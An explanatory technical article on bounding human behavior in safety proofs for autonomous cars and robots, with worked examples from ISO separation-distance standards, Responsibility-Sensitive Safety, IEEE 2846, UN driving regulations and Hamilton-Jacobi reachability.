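# Worst-case and game-theoretic bounds on human behavior in safety proofs

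## Why a safety proof might bound people instead of predicting them

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement, whereas testing only tries the system on examples. Engineers already use it on computer hardware, aircraft controllers and security software. When a machine works near people, the proof also needs an assumption about what those people will do, because a self-driving car that is safe beside a pedestrian who stands still may kill one who runs.

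One way to supply the assumption about human behavior is to predict what the person will do. Another is to define a set of things the person might do, called the admissible behavior set, and prove that the machine stays safe for every one of them, without assigning likelihoods. This works only if the set includes what people really do and is still narrow enough for the machine to do something useful.

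### What a guarantee is relative to

A safety proof covers only a mathematical description of the world. The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) divides that description and its checking into three components. The world model describes how the machine's outputs change its surroundings. The safety specification states which of those changes are acceptable. The verifier checks whether the machine meets the specification within the world model and produces a certificate that outsiders can audit. A proof needs a world model to constrain outcomes ("nobody is hit"), because without one it can only constrain how outputs depend on inputs ("if the camera shows a red light, brake").

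*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding document of a research programme at the British government funder ARIA, gives an example of a precise specification. The probability that someone comes to harm under the AI controller who would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing must stay below one in ten thousand.

Any faults in the world model carry over into such a number. Yu (2026) warns in *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, because errors in observation, memory or simulated dynamics can lead to unsafe decisions. In the human part of the model, for example, a pedestrian forecaster that is right nearly all the time may still be wrong when someone steps into the road, and a proof that relied on its forecast would not cover that case.

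### One car, one pedestrian, three models

Suppose a car approaches a crossing where a woman is standing at the kerb. The simplest model of her is a single prediction that she will keep standing there. Under that model, it is trivial to prove that the car can safely drive past, but the proof no longer holds if she takes a step.

Something close to this happened in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Radar detected her about 5.6 seconds before impact, before she had entered the vehicle's lane. The software classified her first as a vehicle and then as several other things, and it failed to predict that her path would cross the vehicle's. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (quoted in Fortune, 2019). Signs on the median prohibited crossing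 there, but it was quite easy to foresee that people would. The NTSB noted that the nearest crosswalks were 380 feet away in one direction and 2,700 feet in the other, and that a decorative strip of red brick on the median looked like a pathway.

Researchers more often model people with a probability distribution. *Off The Beaten Sidewalk* (2020) samples the paths a pedestrian might take near moving vehicles. Its model learns from data when people give way, and it learned that a vehicle influences walkers much as a curb about 3 metres from the car would. With a model like this, the verifier can try to prove a statement such as "the probability of a collision is below one in a million". The statement holds as long as people keep behaving with the frequencies in the model. Dalrymple and colleagues give an example where they might not. A car that has driven a million miles without an intervention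 probably has a low estimated failure rate, but the estimate may no longer hold if human drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them.

The remaining option is a set of possible behaviors without probabilities, which computer scientists call nondeterminism. The model lists what may happen but not how likely each item is. The woman at the kerb may stand, walk or turn back, at any speed up to some limit, and the car has to be safe in each case. The survey *Human Motion Trajectory Prediction* (2019) describes one forecasting method that uses a set of allowable actions where other methods use a probability distribution over the person's next action. *Experimental Validation of Safe MPC for Autonomous Driving in Uncertain Environments* (2023) notes that walking is hard to model in detail because it depends on personal preference, the surroundings and other pedestrians.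 Its planner therefore gives each road user an uncertainty set and keeps the car from getting too close to that set. Where a footpath forks, the prediction includes every branch.

A safety proof that bounds human behavior stays valid when behaviors within the bound become more or less common. If jaywalking becomes twice as common, a guarantee based on a probability distribution needs recalculating, but one based on a set that already includes jaywalking still holds. The drawback is that the set treats a one-in-a-million lunge the same as an everyday step off the kerb.

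### The proposal in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a world model will often have to include human behavior, but they call it "dubious" to presuppose a model of people that is both interpretable and highly accurate. Such a model, they add, would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They propose modelling human behavior with nondeterminism instead of predicting it, which gives up accuracy but keeps interpretability. In a footnote, they explain that the world model may specify a set or class of possible behaviors for each human, and the verifier must then validate the safety specification for each behavior profile in the set.

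That passage contains two arguments of unequal strength. The one about general intelligence is partly a worry about whether anyone can build the model, and that worry weakens as AI systems improve. There is also a circularity that better AI would not remove, because a verifier that used a general AI to predict people would rely on one unproven system to certify another. The argument from interpretability seems more durable. Human auditors are supposed to inspect the world model, since every certificate depends on it. They can inspect the sentence "pedestrians move at no more than so many metres per second" in a way that they cannot inspect a billion learned parameters, however well those parameters forecast.

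A model can use both sets and probabilities. Each behavior in the set may be random, and in Dalrymple and colleagues' formal definition, the world model returns a set of probability distributions for each state and action. In their sketch of a self-driving car, they expect models to be mostly stochastic, with some parts learned from data. A designer could thus use probabilities for sensor noise, where measurements support them, and a set of possible behaviors, without probabilities, for the pedestrian. The guarantee would then be that the probability of harm is at most p for every behavior in the set. Dalrymple states the programme's target in the same form, as a limit on risk that holds for every member of an infinite family of plausible starting conditions.

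Dalrymple says that some spaces of possibilities come with no probability measure, or even a natural way to define "evenly spread". Suppose the pedestrian's options are divided into standing still and stepping out. Spreading belief evenly gives a one-half chance that she steps out. If the options are instead standing still, walking out and running out, the chance becomes two thirds, although nothing about her has changed. Economists call uncertainty without such probabilities Knightian uncertainty, and on this view a model needs room for it alongside the ordinary probabilistic kind. A Bayesian can still choose a prior, but the certificate then depends on that choice, and an auditor has little to check it against.

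Other researchers would rather improve the prediction. Because people react to a robot's movements, *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) recommends building theory of mind (a representation of what the other person intends) into the machine's simulated futures. It also calls for combining the learned parts with control theory or formal verification, so that predictions are not unconstrained extrapolations. The two approaches can therefore be combined, with the machine using a good forecast to choose an efficient path and a bound to decide which paths are permissible.

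Another argument for worst-case statements comes from engineering. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a US National Science Foundation workshop, notes that probabilistic guarantees are hard to integrate when reasoning about larger systems, particularly those that mix AI with traditional software.

Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (version 2.0, May 2026) keeps ARIA's aim of a modelling language that can represent both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, but the programme's first applications are in cybersecurity. The document lists robotics in human environments as one of many possible later domains.

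### Soundness, conservatism and the imagined opponent

The essay *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* uses a distinction from formal methods to answer an obvious objection, that a guarantee about a model guarantees nothing about the world. A model is sound if everything that follows from it is true, and complete if every truth follows from it. Safety requires only soundness. For example, a model can correctly place a temperature below 50 degrees without specifying its exact value. Formal methods researchers call such a model a sound overapproximation, because it allows for everything that really happens and usually for much that does not.

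A bound on human behavior is sound if its set of admissible behaviors contains everything the people in question will in fact do. The reply to the map-and-territory complaint is good but limited. Containing the truth requires far less than matching it, but the claim that the set contains the truth is still a factual one and needs evidence. Physics and a thermometer can support the claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, and the claim that pedestrians will not do something needs comparable support.

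The cost of overapproximating is conservatism, meaning the useful action lost because the set includes conduct that never occurs. Game theory gives a compact way to see where the loss comes from. Write π for the machine's policy (its rule for choosing actions), h for one way the person might behave, H for the admissible behavior set, and L(π, h) for the probability of harm when the two meet. The guarantee says that L(π, h) ≤ p for every h in H, which is the same as saying that the largest value of L over H is at most p. The most cautious choice of policy solves

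min over π of [ max over h in H of L(π, h) ].

This is the minimax problem of choosing the move whose worst outcome is least bad, as though an opponent would see the move and pick the most damaging reply. Treating the pedestrian as that opponent is convenient, even though pedestrians don't want to be hit, because a policy that is safe against the most damaging reply is also safe against every other reply.

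Now let H′ be a larger set that contains H. Two lines show what the enlargement does:

For every π, max over H of L(π, h) ≤ max over H′ of L(π, h).

Every policy that is provably safe against H′ is therefore provably safe against H, so enlarging the set can only remove policies from the list.

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly a worst-case bound rules out policies. The specification is that the car and the pedestrian never meet on the crossing, and the example ignores reaction time. A car 5 metres long, travelling at 10 metres per second and able to brake at 5 metres per second squared, needs 10 metres to stop. Once it is closer than that, it can't stop before the crossing, and its rear bumper takes 1.5 seconds from that point to get clear. If the set allows the pedestrian to walk along the crossing at up to 2 metres per second, she can cover 3 metres in that time. The proof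 for keeping up this speed therefore holds only if she stands at least 3 metres from the car's path. If the set allows her to run at 5 metres per second, the distance grows to 7.5 metres.

Slowing down hardly helps, because a slower car also takes longer to clear the crossing. The best steady speed, about 7 metres per second, only reduces the required distance from 3 metres to about 2.8. So if she waits a metre from the lane, the car cannot provably pass safely at any steady speed.

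*Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023) describes the same standstill in its motivating example. Two autonomous vehicles approach a zebra crossing with one pedestrian on it, and conventional methods overestimate the region she might reach by so much that neither vehicle can proceed.

A bound on human behavior can be so wide that no useful action is provably safe. The guarantee is then vacuous, as it would be for a car that is safe only because it stays parked. In the extreme case, the bound allows every conceivable behavior. Dalrymple and colleagues place proofs that hold in all possible worlds at the top of their scale of rigor and suggest them for components such as sensors, but they say nobody will be able to use that rigor for social phenomena.

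The other failure is that people break the bound. An exceedance is an occasion on which a person acts outside the admissible behavior set. The guarantee doesn't cover what happens next, even though the proof contains no mistake. Even rare exceedances can matter. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple calculation for world-model errors in general that applies directly here. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proven safe over n steps is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, that minimum is about 37 percent if ε is one in a thousand, and about 99.9 percent if ε is one in a million. The true risk may be much lower than these figures suggest, since most exceedances hurt nobody, but the proof doesn't establish that.

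A runtime monitor offers some protection by switching to a more cautious controller when it detects something the model doesn't allow. It helps less if a pedestrian is only two metres from the bumper when they do something outside the model.

### What a bound can rest on

Narrowing the set of human behaviors a proof allows for lets the system do more useful things, but makes it more likely that someone will act outside the set. A designer therefore needs a reason to believe people will stay within the narrower set, and there are four main kinds of reason.

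- Physical capacity limits what a body can do, such as how fast a person can run or change direction. It is the ground to choose when harm could follow within seconds and the machine knows nothing of the person's intentions, because it holds whatever the person wants.
- Rules and norms limit what people are supposed to do. They suit settings where physical limits alone would bring the machine to a halt and where records show that people mostly comply. The survey *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (2020) lists a 2018 method by Koschi and colleagues that predicts sets of pedestrian positions from formalized traffic rules. The median in Tempe, with its four prohibition signs, is a reminder of how such a bound breaks.
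- Incentives limit what people have reason to do. This ground fits auctions, markets and other settings where the designer writes the payoffs and can make one choice the best for each participant whatever the others choose.
- Limited errors of reasoning allow people to fall short of their own best choice, though only by a stated amount. This is the ground for cases where people's goals are reasonably clear, their mistakes are frequent, and there are enough data to say how large the mistakes get.

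A designer can combine two sets of possible human behavior by taking their overlap. If both sets are sound, the overlap is also sound and usually smaller than either, which lets the system take some useful actions that a larger set would rule out. If either set is unsound, so is the overlap. For example, combining a reliable limit on running speed with the assumption that pedestrians obey signs gives a bound that is only as trustworthy as that assumption.

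## Setting limits from bodies, traffic rules and foreseeable conduct

Engineers already put bounds on human behavior into safety rules. For example, a factory standard contains a walking speed, and a traffic regulation may contain the hardest braking an automated car must expect from the car in front. The values people choose for these bounds determine how close a machine may come to people and how fast it may move near them.

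### Factory robots and walking speed

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a standard, ISO 13855, for how far a safety device must stand from a dangerous machine. A typical device is a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the machine when somebody breaks one. The third and current edition is ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024). A guide from a manufacturer of such devices, Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, gives the formula as

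S = (K × T) + DDS + Z.

Here S is the required distance, and K is the person's approach speed, which is 1.6 metres per second for a walking body and 2 metres per second for a reaching arm. T is the time from detection until the machine is no longer dangerous, DDS is how far a hand or body can get past the device before it reacts, and Z is an extra allowance. If T is half a second, someone walking covers 0.8 metres in that time, so the curtain has to be at least 0.8 metres plus DDS and Z away.

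The formula only works for people who are walking or reaching. The ISO standard excludes running, jumping and falling, and it covers people aged 14 and over. It describes the two speeds as time tested and proven in practice. That is a claim about how people behave around machines, since almost any worker can move faster than 1.6 metres per second. The bound therefore combines a physical limit with the norm that people don't run on the factory floor.

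A robot arm complicates the calculation because the danger itself moves. In 2016 ISO published a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, for people and robots who work side by side, and the 2025 edition of its industrial robot standard, ISO 10218, took in that material. The 2011 edition had only listed "speed and separation monitoring" among four methods of collaboration, without details of how to implement it, as Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, explain. Under this method the robot slows down or stops so that it never comes closer than the protective separation distance. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* defines this as the smallest distance from which the robot can still stop before it hits someone. It is a sum:

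S_p = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z.

The person approaches at speed v_h throughout the robot's reaction time T_r and braking time T_s. The robot keeps moving at v_r while it reacts, then covers its braking distance S_s. C allows for the person's reach, and Z for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot.

Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, use realistic values: a person who walks at 1.6 metres per second, and a robot that reacts in 0.15 seconds, brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared and keeps a margin of 0.25 metres. If the arm is moving at 1 metre per second, it takes 0.4 seconds and 0.2 metres to brake. During the 0.55 seconds of reaction and braking, the person covers 1.6 × 0.55 = 0.88 metres and the robot covers 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.35 metres. Adding the margin gives a total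 of 1.48 metres, more than half of which comes from the assumed walking speed.

Engineers can also solve the formula for the robot's speed. This arm may move at about 0.56 metres per second when a person is one metre away, and it has to stand still when the person is about half a metre away.

Designers do not all assume the same walking speed. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) uses 0.8 metres per second, on the ground that the workspace is small. The experiments in *Perceived safety in human–cobot interaction for fixed-path and real-time motion planning algorithms* use 2 metres per second. For the arm in the example, the choice makes this difference:

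| Assumed speed of the person | Required distance |
|---|---|
| 0.8 m/s (small workspace) | 1.04 m |
| 1.6 m/s (ISO walking speed) | 1.48 m |
| 2 m/s (ISO reaching speed) | 1.70 m |
| 5 m/s (a run, which ISO leaves out) | 3.35 m |

If the arm keeps only the 1.48 metres and the person runs at it, they will meet while the arm is still moving.

Even the walking assumption greatly reduces a robot's output. Parma and colleagues simulated a pick-and-place robot for 15,000 seconds beside recorded human movements. With a controller that applied the standard speed limit, the robot averaged 15 percent of its normal pace and completed 41 laps. With one of their alternatives, which also accounts for the person's acceleration and can dodge the person, it completed 994 laps but strayed badly from its path. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of better information about the person, since the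 standard controller could not leave its path at all.

With legged robots, the machine's contribution to the required distance becomes uncertain too. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) examines a humanoid behind a light curtain. The humanoid may walk toward the curtain, so its speed adds to the person's, and its stopping time depends on how it balances and where it is in its stride. The study uses the worst stopping time the engineers measured and does not present the resulting distance as certified.

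A factory can defend such bounds partly because it controls who comes in, whereas a carmaker cannot control who uses public roads. ISO (2025) excludes places open to the public from the scope of its robot standard.

### The following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), three researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, made the best-known attempt to write down bounds for traffic. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* presents their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They wanted a proof because they thought testing could not establish safety. Showing by driving alone that a car causes no more than one fatal accident per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles, and the driving would have to be repeated after any change to the planning software.

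The starting point is the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. A driver who allowed for everything others might do could not drive at all, so drivers make reasonable assumptions about how badly others will behave. They plan for a reasonable worst case, meaning the most harmful behavior they consider plausible enough to plan for, much as governments do for disasters. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) expresses these assumptions as numbers.

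Take two cars in one lane. The rear car has speed v_r and the front car v_f. The rear car needs a response time ρ to notice that the front car is braking, and may accelerate by at most a during that time. Afterwards it brakes by at least b. The front car never brakes harder than B. The smallest safe gap is then

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B),

or zero if this comes out negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the front car.

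If both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the required gap is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres. If the front car could stop instantly, as if it had hit a wall, the last term would be zero and the required gap would be 65.4 metres. With cars 5 metres long, a lane carries about 1,590 cars an hour at the shorter gap and about 1,020 at the longer one, so allowing for an instant stop would reduce the road's capacity by about a third.

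The proof that a car following this rule never hits the one in front works by induction. The situation is dangerous when the gap is shorter than d. At the moment it becomes dangerous, the gap is just long enough for the rear car to respond and brake to a halt without touching the front car. So either the gap becomes safe again or the rear car stops, and it may not start again until the gap is safe. The same argument applies each time the situation becomes dangerous. The car can treat each neighbor separately and obey the strictest of the resulting limits, which keeps the amount of computation low in dense traffic. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof of the car-following rule in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix software and physical motion, and describes a way to turn the model into code that keeps the proven property.

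All of this depends on B, the hardest braking the rear car assumes the front car can manage. Suppose the front car brakes at 10 metres per second squared, but the rear car has allowed for only 8. In the worst case, the rear car has 5 metres less room than it needs and hits the front car, which has already stopped, at about 6 metres per second. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the rear car cannot know how good the front car's brakes are, and that a larger B makes the assumption fail less often but the driving more defensive. They conclude that regulators should set the values.

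### A guarantee about blame

RSS cannot guarantee that its car will never be in a crash, whatever parameter values are chosen. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car surrounded by other cars on a multi-lane highway. The car cannot prevent a neighbor from swerving into it, and it could avoid all such situations only by staying parked.

The proof therefore only has to show that the car never causes a crash. RSS builds on five rules: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, give right of way instead of taking it, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid any accident that you can avoid without causing another. It then defines a "proper response" to each dangerous situation, and a driver who fails to respond properly is responsible for the accident. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) likewise describes the result as a policy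 under which the car won't be held responsible for an accident, rather than one that guarantees there will be none.

The mathematics shows that there are no collisions if every road user responds properly, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call "utopia". In real traffic some people will not respond properly, and in principle the guarantee could hold for a car that other drivers hit every week. The proof also can't settle whether a court would accept its definition of responsibility.

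Still, the fifth rule does not let the car simply rely on its right of way. In the Tempe crash, the signs against crossing would not have excused the Uber vehicle under that rule, because it had time to brake. The formal version of the rule is weaker than the rest of RSS, however, because it drops worst-case reasoning once another car has left the admissible behavior set. The RSS car then looks for an escape based on a single prediction, that the other car will keep its present acceleration until it stops or, if it is speeding up, indefinitely.

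### IEEE 2846 and who picks the numbers

Mobileye hoped that regulators would set the values, but this has happened only in part. In April 2022 the engineering association IEEE published a standard, IEEE 2846, which lists the assumptions a developer must make about other road users but does not set their values.

According to an overview that IEEE (2022) gave shortly before publication, the standard describes common driving situations and the quantities that need a limit in each. When the car follows another vehicle, the developer must assume some maximum braking by that vehicle. When a pedestrian is crossing, possibly against the signal, the developer must assume a maximum for the pedestrian's speed, how quickly they change direction and how long they take to respond. Other situations cover junctions where a parked bus or a hill hides people from view. Each limit appears as a symbol without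 a value.

The limits are supposed to describe "reasonably foreseeable" behavior, which the overview defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". IEEE found only two relevant numbers in regulation at that time. German rules let an automated car assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared. UN rules for lane-keeping systems treat any braking above 5 metres per second squared by the automated car itself as an emergency manoeuvre. Using the German figure in the RSS example increases the following distance from 40.4 to 45.4 metres.

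Published pedestrian speeds vary widely, so a developer can choose from a wide range of limits. IEEE's review of published measurements includes an average of 1.5 metres per second at a crosswalk, a maximum of 4.6 for jaywalkers at an intersection, and a running maximum of 12.4, about the top speed of a world-record sprinter. In the earlier example of a car that needs 1.5 seconds to clear a crossing, a pedestrian would have to be at least 2.3 metres away if the limit is 1.5 metres per second, and 18.6 metres away if it is 12.4.

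IEEE 3321-2024, a companion document published in April 2025, helps with the choice. According to IEEE (2025), it includes methods for finding reasonable values in a given setting, updating them as a situation unfolds and checking them against the developer's performance goals. IEEE has also approved 2846a-2025, an amendment to the main standard, which its working group lists as awaiting publication. The amended standard still defines a minimum set of assumptions. It does not cover errors in perceiving or predicting road users, and the working group states that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the overall system.

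The developer picks the numbers unless a regulator has set them, but the standard makes the developer's choices visible. An auditor can ask what maximum speed a company assumed for pedestrians and where the figure came from, and traffic data can show how often people exceed it.

### Cutting illegal maneuvers out of the set

Traffic law can narrow a physical bound on where another car could go. Matthias Althoff, Markus Koschi and Christian Pek, who worked on automated driving at the Technical University of Munich, helped develop a method called set-based prediction. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) describes how the computer first works out all the space that the other car could physically occupy in the next few seconds, then removes the parts that the car could occupy only by breaking a traffic rule.

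The second step matters on an ordinary two-lane road, where an oncoming driver is physically able to swerve into the wrong lane at any moment. Under the RSS formula for cars that meet head-on, with the numbers used above, two cars at 20 metres per second need about 131 metres between them to stop before they touch, even if both drivers brake. A car that had to allow for the swerve could hardly use the road, but it can drive normally if the set is limited to oncoming drivers keeping to their own lane.

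Deleting the forbidden areas from the set of places another car could reach still leaves the set too large, because the car could reach some of the remaining places only by driving through a forbidden one. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* uses the example of a road with a no-passing sign and computes a region guaranteed to contain every trajectory that stays legal throughout.

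When someone breaks a rule, the method stops applying that rule to them, and their set grows back toward what physics allows. The automated car also keeps a fallback ready, such as braking to a standstill, but it has checked this fallback only against lawful behavior. The method therefore handles violations already under way much better than sudden ones. It deals well with a driver who is in the wrong lane 300 metres away, but may be no help against one who swerves at 60 metres.

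One remedy is to predict the violation. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey, distinguishes predictors that assume people will follow the rules from predictors that try to detect or forecast violations, and mentions better prediction of illegal lane changes on highway data. A forecast could restore the larger set before the swerve begins. But safety in those cases would then depend on the forecast, and a bound was supposed to remove that dependence.

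### The competent and careful driver

United Nations regulators mostly compare the automated car with a good human driver instead of listing what other road users may do. Their draft regulation of January 2026 requires a system to be free from unreasonable risk and to perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

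This sets an indirect bound on other people's conduct, because the car has to cope with whatever such a driver could. An older regulation, UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping, defines a model driver numerically. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge a risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking, and then brakes at up to 0.774 times gravity. A simulation can check whether that driver would have avoided a given crash. At 20 metres per second, the model driver travels 23 metres before the brakes come on, so it probably could not avoid a much slower car that cuts in 15 metres ahead.

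The new rules rely less on such calculations. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* describe them as based more on the manufacturer's safety management, a documented safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks. That suits systems that must handle open-ended traffic, but someone still has to translate "competent and careful" into speeds and reaction times before a verifier can use it in a proof. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a guidance document on the requirements was still in draft, with further restructuring due before a September 2026 meeting.

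The UN's vehicle forum approved the rules in June 2026, and they were expected to enter into force in about a month (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The regulation provisionally numbered 185, under the UN's 1958 vehicle agreement, takes longer. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified the countries in the agreement that they had six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of that period, in late January 2027.

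### Disputes over what is foreseeable

All of these road rules depend on a debatable judgment about what people can reasonably be expected to do. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, which would take that judgment away from developers. A company that assumes gentler braking by the car in front, or slower pedestrians, gets a car that drives more briskly and is easier to sell.

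The IEEE definition does little to constrain the choice because it sets no threshold for a "credible or measurable" rate. Once a fleet has driven enough billions of miles, even a one-in-a-billion lunge into the road has a measurable rate, so on a literal reading the set of foreseeable behaviors keeps growing as data accumulate. IEEE clearly does not intend that reading, since its overview uses a pedestrian suddenly jumping sideways into the road as an example of what experience teaches drivers to discount.

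Experts also disagree about whose behavior counts. In May 2026 an expert from Sentient Futures, a group concerned with AI and animals, proposed adding animals to the UN definition of "other road users". According to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the draft already listed animal behaviors in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. Some experts asked whether a car should then have to respond to insects, and participants postponed the question until July.

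Defenders of the standard reply that nobody can drive without such assumptions. IEEE (2023) notes that human drivers rely on daily experience to judge what others will do, and that formal models make an automated car's assumptions transparent and verifiable. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that assuming the extreme worst case would make driving impossible. This is a convincing argument for some limit short of the physical one, but a weaker one for letting the manufacturer choose it. If Uber had published its assumptions before the Tempe crash, outsiders could have objected that jaywalkers were missing.

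## Computing safety against a worst-case person

The RSS following distance takes only a line of algebra to derive because the worst case is obviously the car in front braking as hard as it can. Most encounters are harder to analyze. When a car and a cyclist can both steer, the cyclist's most dangerous move depends on how the car will respond, and the car's best response depends on what the cyclist could do after that.

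Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the safe set, which contains the situations from which the machine can stay safe whatever the person does within the admissible behavior set. It treats the encounter as a game in which the person picks the most harmful admissible action at every moment while the machine tries to avoid harm.

### The recursion

The calculation starts from a joint state x, which contains everything about the machine and the person that affects what can happen next, such as the gap between them, their speeds and their headings. The designer marks some states as failures, such as all those in which the two bodies touch. A margin function g(x), often the distance between the bodies, is negative in the failure states and zero or more everywhere else. A model of motion f(x, u, h) gives the next state when the machine takes action u and the person takes action h.

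The value V(x) is the smallest margin that will ever occur from x onward if the machine acts as well as it can and the person acts as harmfully as the admissible behavior set H allows. It satisfies

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of [ min over h in H of V(f(x, u, h)) ] }.

The inner minimum gives the person's most damaging reply to a given machine action, and the maximum gives the machine action whose worst reply does the least damage. The comparison with g(x) accounts for the current safety margin. Without it, a car that hit a pedestrian and kept going would count as safe, because its later margins would all be acceptable. The safe set consists of the states where V(x) is at least zero.

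Since V appears on both sides, the computer starts with V equal to g and applies the formula repeatedly. After k rounds, V is the smallest margin over the next k steps. The values never rise from one round to the next, and once they stop changing, V holds for all future time.

Rufus Isaacs, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, founded the theory of such games in the 1950s while studying pursuit and evasion. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, turned it into a practical tool for verification. When time is continuous, f gives the rate at which the state changes, and the recursion becomes a partial differential equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation:

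∂V/∂t + min{ 0, max over u of [ min over h in H of ∇V · f(x, u, h) ] } = 0.

The term ∇V · f is the rate at which V changes as the state moves. Mitchell and colleagues proved that the solution gives the exact set of unsafe states, and they released software that approximates the solution. In their motivating example, two aircraft must stay five miles apart. The unsafe region extends many miles in front of an aircraft but hardly at all behind it, because the aircraft always moves forward.

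### A game worked by hand

Suppose a robot moves toward a person down a corridor divided into cells. At each step, the robot can change its speed by at most one cell per step, and then moves that step at the new speed. It cannot reverse. The person can also close the gap by at most one cell per step. The system fails if the two touch while the robot is moving.

Let d be the gap in cells and v the robot's speed. When the robot is moving (v > 0), the margin is d − 1, so a gap of one cell is just enough. When the robot is at rest (v = 0), the margin is a large constant, because contact then does not count as a failure.

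A robot at rest can stay at rest, so its value is the large constant. At speed 1 the robot can stop on the next step, so only the present gap matters and V = d − 1. At speed 2 it does best to brake to speed 1. The robot then closes the gap by one cell and the person by up to one more, so V(d, 2) = V(d − 2, 1) = d − 3. At speed 3 the robot brakes to speed 2 and the gap shrinks by up to three cells, so V(d, 3) = V(d − 3, 2) = d − 6, and the robot needs a gap of 6 cells.

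Playing the game out confirms this. From a gap of 6, the robot brakes to speed 2 and the gap shrinks to 3. It then brakes to speed 1, the gap shrinks to 1, and the robot stops. From a gap of 5, the person reaches the robot while it is still moving at speed 1.

The required gap depends on how many cells per step the person can close:

| Robot's speed | Person stands still | Person closes up to 1 cell | Person closes up to 2 cells |
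|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 |

In general the gap is v(v − 1)/2 + c(v − 1) + 1, where c is the number of cells the person can close per step. Each increase of one in c adds two cells to the gap when the robot moves at speed 3 and three cells at speed 4, so conservative assumptions about the person increase the gap more for a faster robot.

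The value also shows how far the person can exceed the assumed limit on their movement without being hit. Suppose the proof assumes the person moves at most one cell per step, but they once lunge two cells. A robot at speed 3 with a gap of 6 has V = 0 and will hit the person if they also move closer on the other step. With a gap of 7, the robot has V = 1 and still stops in time.

The result depends heavily on what counts as failure. If contact with a stationary robot also counted, the person could walk up to the robot from any distance, so V would be negative everywhere and the guarantee would cover no states. The guarantee would be useful again if the robot could back away as fast as the person approaches and had room to. RSS avoids the same problem by treating a car that responds properly as blameless.

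### Who moves first

In the recursion, the maximum over machine actions is outside the minimum over human actions. The machine therefore commits first at each step, and the person responds knowing what it chose. This order matters a great deal when the person's worst move depends on the machine's, but it makes no difference in the corridor game, because closing in is always the person's most harmful move.

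Suppose a robot and a person are about to meet in a corridor with two lanes, and each must pick one. The margin is 1 if they pick different lanes and −1 if they pick the same one. If the robot commits first, a malicious person can always pick the same lane, so the value is −1. If the person commits first, the robot takes the other lane and the value is 1. The recursion has the robot commit first, so a robot that relies on it would have to stop before reaching this point.

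This order suits a proof even though real pedestrians are not opponents. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) explain in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* that one of the possible disturbances will happen to be the worst one for the action the controller chose.

The standard continuous-time theory limits the person's advantage by letting their strategy depend on what the machine has done and is doing, but not on what it will do later. Mitchell and colleagues chose this arrangement over one where each side sees only the current state, which would describe real controllers better but is harder to turn into an equation. They showed that their choice can only enlarge the unsafe set, so any error overstates the danger. Carnegie Mellon's Intent Lab, a robotics group, describes the resulting loss as slight. The loss disappears when each side's action adds a separate term to the motion, as in many models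 of two vehicles.

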